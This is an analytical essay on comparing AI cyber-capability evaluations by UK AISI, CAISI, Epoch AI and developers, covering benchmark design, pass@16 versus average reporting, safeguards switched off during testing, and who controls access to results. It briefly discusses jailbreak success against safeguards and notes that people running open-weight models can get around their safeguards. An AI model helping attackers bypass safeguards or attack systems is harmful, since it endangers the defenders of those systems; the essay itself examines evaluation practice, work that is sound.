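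In the table, DeepSeek V4 scores 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini drops by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%, so DeepSeek V4's lower private score is little evidence that it had seen the public answers in training. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones better.

CAISI's setup could also have affected the result. It ran all the models in a simple ReAct scaffold and allowed one million tokens per task on the hacking puzzles and PortBench, with some tokens counted more heavily than others. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. A scaffold designed for DeepSeek V4 might have raised its scores, but a larger token budget might have widened the gap, since AISI found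 that newer and stronger models gained most from extra tokens. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it was running the model correctly, but that benchmark is a set of questions and doesn't test the agent setup.

Results from AISI's cyber range are closer to CAISI's estimate than to DeepSeek's. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about seven months earlier, so the gap in hacking seems likely to be well over two months. In mathematics, the table shows no gap with Opus 4.6. A single figure for the whole model therefore isn't much help to someone who cares about one subject.

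### Safeguards and the comparison with Kimi K3

A comparison of models' capabilities may not show what an attacker could get from each one. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the best US models, the US models had their safeguards switched off. The public versions of the US models have safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Suppose a US model with its safeguards off finishes The Last Ones in 65% of runs, about the average for the two best models, and an attacker gets only one attempt in ten past the safeguards of the public version. The attacker would succeed in 6.5% of attempts, compared with 10% for Kimi K3. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a persistent attacker might do much better, but the example shows how a weaker model could be more useful to someone without special access. Safeguards offer little protection with open-weight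 models because, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2, people who run such a model themselves can get around them.

The joint assessment's overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is also less certain than its ratings for other models. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run, so the rating comes only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks and has a wider confidence interval.

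UK AISI and CAISI described Kimi K3 as capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", almost the same words AISI had used for Mythos Preview in April. The description is fair for both models, but Kimi K3 had finished one run in ten and Mythos Preview three in ten, so models with the same official description can differ a lot in reliability.

### One success in sixteen, or the average

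Developers and institutes also summarise repeated runs differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports its 15 internal cyber ranges as pass@16, so a range counts as solved if at least one of 16 runs succeeds. AISI usually reports the share of runs that finish. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent runs, OpenAI would have an 81% chance of counting the range as solved, while AISI would report about 10%. Both figures are correct, but comparing them directly would make OpenAI's model look far more capable than one AISI had tested. Epoch's index includes pass@1, pass@8 and pass@12 results from different benchmarks, so the original scores aren't comparable across benchmarks.

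### Who controls access and publication

The developer of a closed model decides who can test it, when, and which version they get. In Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, a critic complains that outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos Preview themselves, and that the conditions of Anthropic's tests and people's role in them were unclear. AISI's tests answered part of this complaint, but most researchers still had to rely on what Anthropic, AISI and Anthropic's partners chose to publish.

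Institutes also need developers' cooperation to measure what a closed model can do with its safeguards off. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards before the public release. In August, OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", and to recommend security controls to those running the riskier tests. Such controls are sensible for a model that can attack real systems, but they also mean few people can check the results.

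Open-weight models give testers more independence. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on computers it controlled, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission to publish an unflattering result. It had less freedom with Kimi K3, which it and UK AISI tested before Moonshot released the weights.

Even published results can be hard to reuse. Epoch AI had to read some of AISI's scores off charts. It left completions of Cooling Tower out of its index because AISI hadn't reported the average number of steps. It also couldn't confirm how the security company XBOW, which had access to Mythos Preview, had run its benchmark.

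Some future results may not be public. Axios reported in the summer that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Secrecy keeps test answers out of training data and dangerous details away from attackers, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes like those researchers have found in public benchmarks. Leading developers were objecting to the government's largely ad hoc testing, and Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to measure how much harm a jailbreak can do. Developers know their safeguards well, but they have an interest in a test that their models will pass.

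### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI may benefit from describing a model as dangerous, because the description also advertises its power. Sceptics of Mythos Preview suspected this, but publicity alone doesn't explain the companies' decisions well. Outside tests confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about exploiting flaws, and OpenAI's caution delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

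Developers also want to sell their models, which gives them a reason to decide that their safeguards are good enough. In the announcement that rated Astra Critical, OpenAI also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. AISI's success on Zero Energy with the safeguards off supports the Critical rating but doesn't show whether the public version is safe. The 91.5% refusal rate comes from OpenAI's own tests, so independent checks would be most valuable here.

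Institutes also have interests that could bias them. AISI needs continued access to unreleased models, which could make it reluctant to embarrass a developer. It could also be too willing to stress the danger, because it works with the NCSC to persuade companies to improve their security. AISI hasn't consistently played down or stressed the danger in its published findings. In April, it described Mythos Preview more cautiously than Anthropic had, and in December it admitted that it had misjudged how long Zero Energy would last.

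CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which gives it an interest in showing that US models lead. In 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of possible risks to US national security. But in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most cost-competitive comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs across the seven ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Because CAISI published these findings, the eight-month gap is harder to dismiss as politics, although CAISI's choice of benchmarks still deserves scrutiny.
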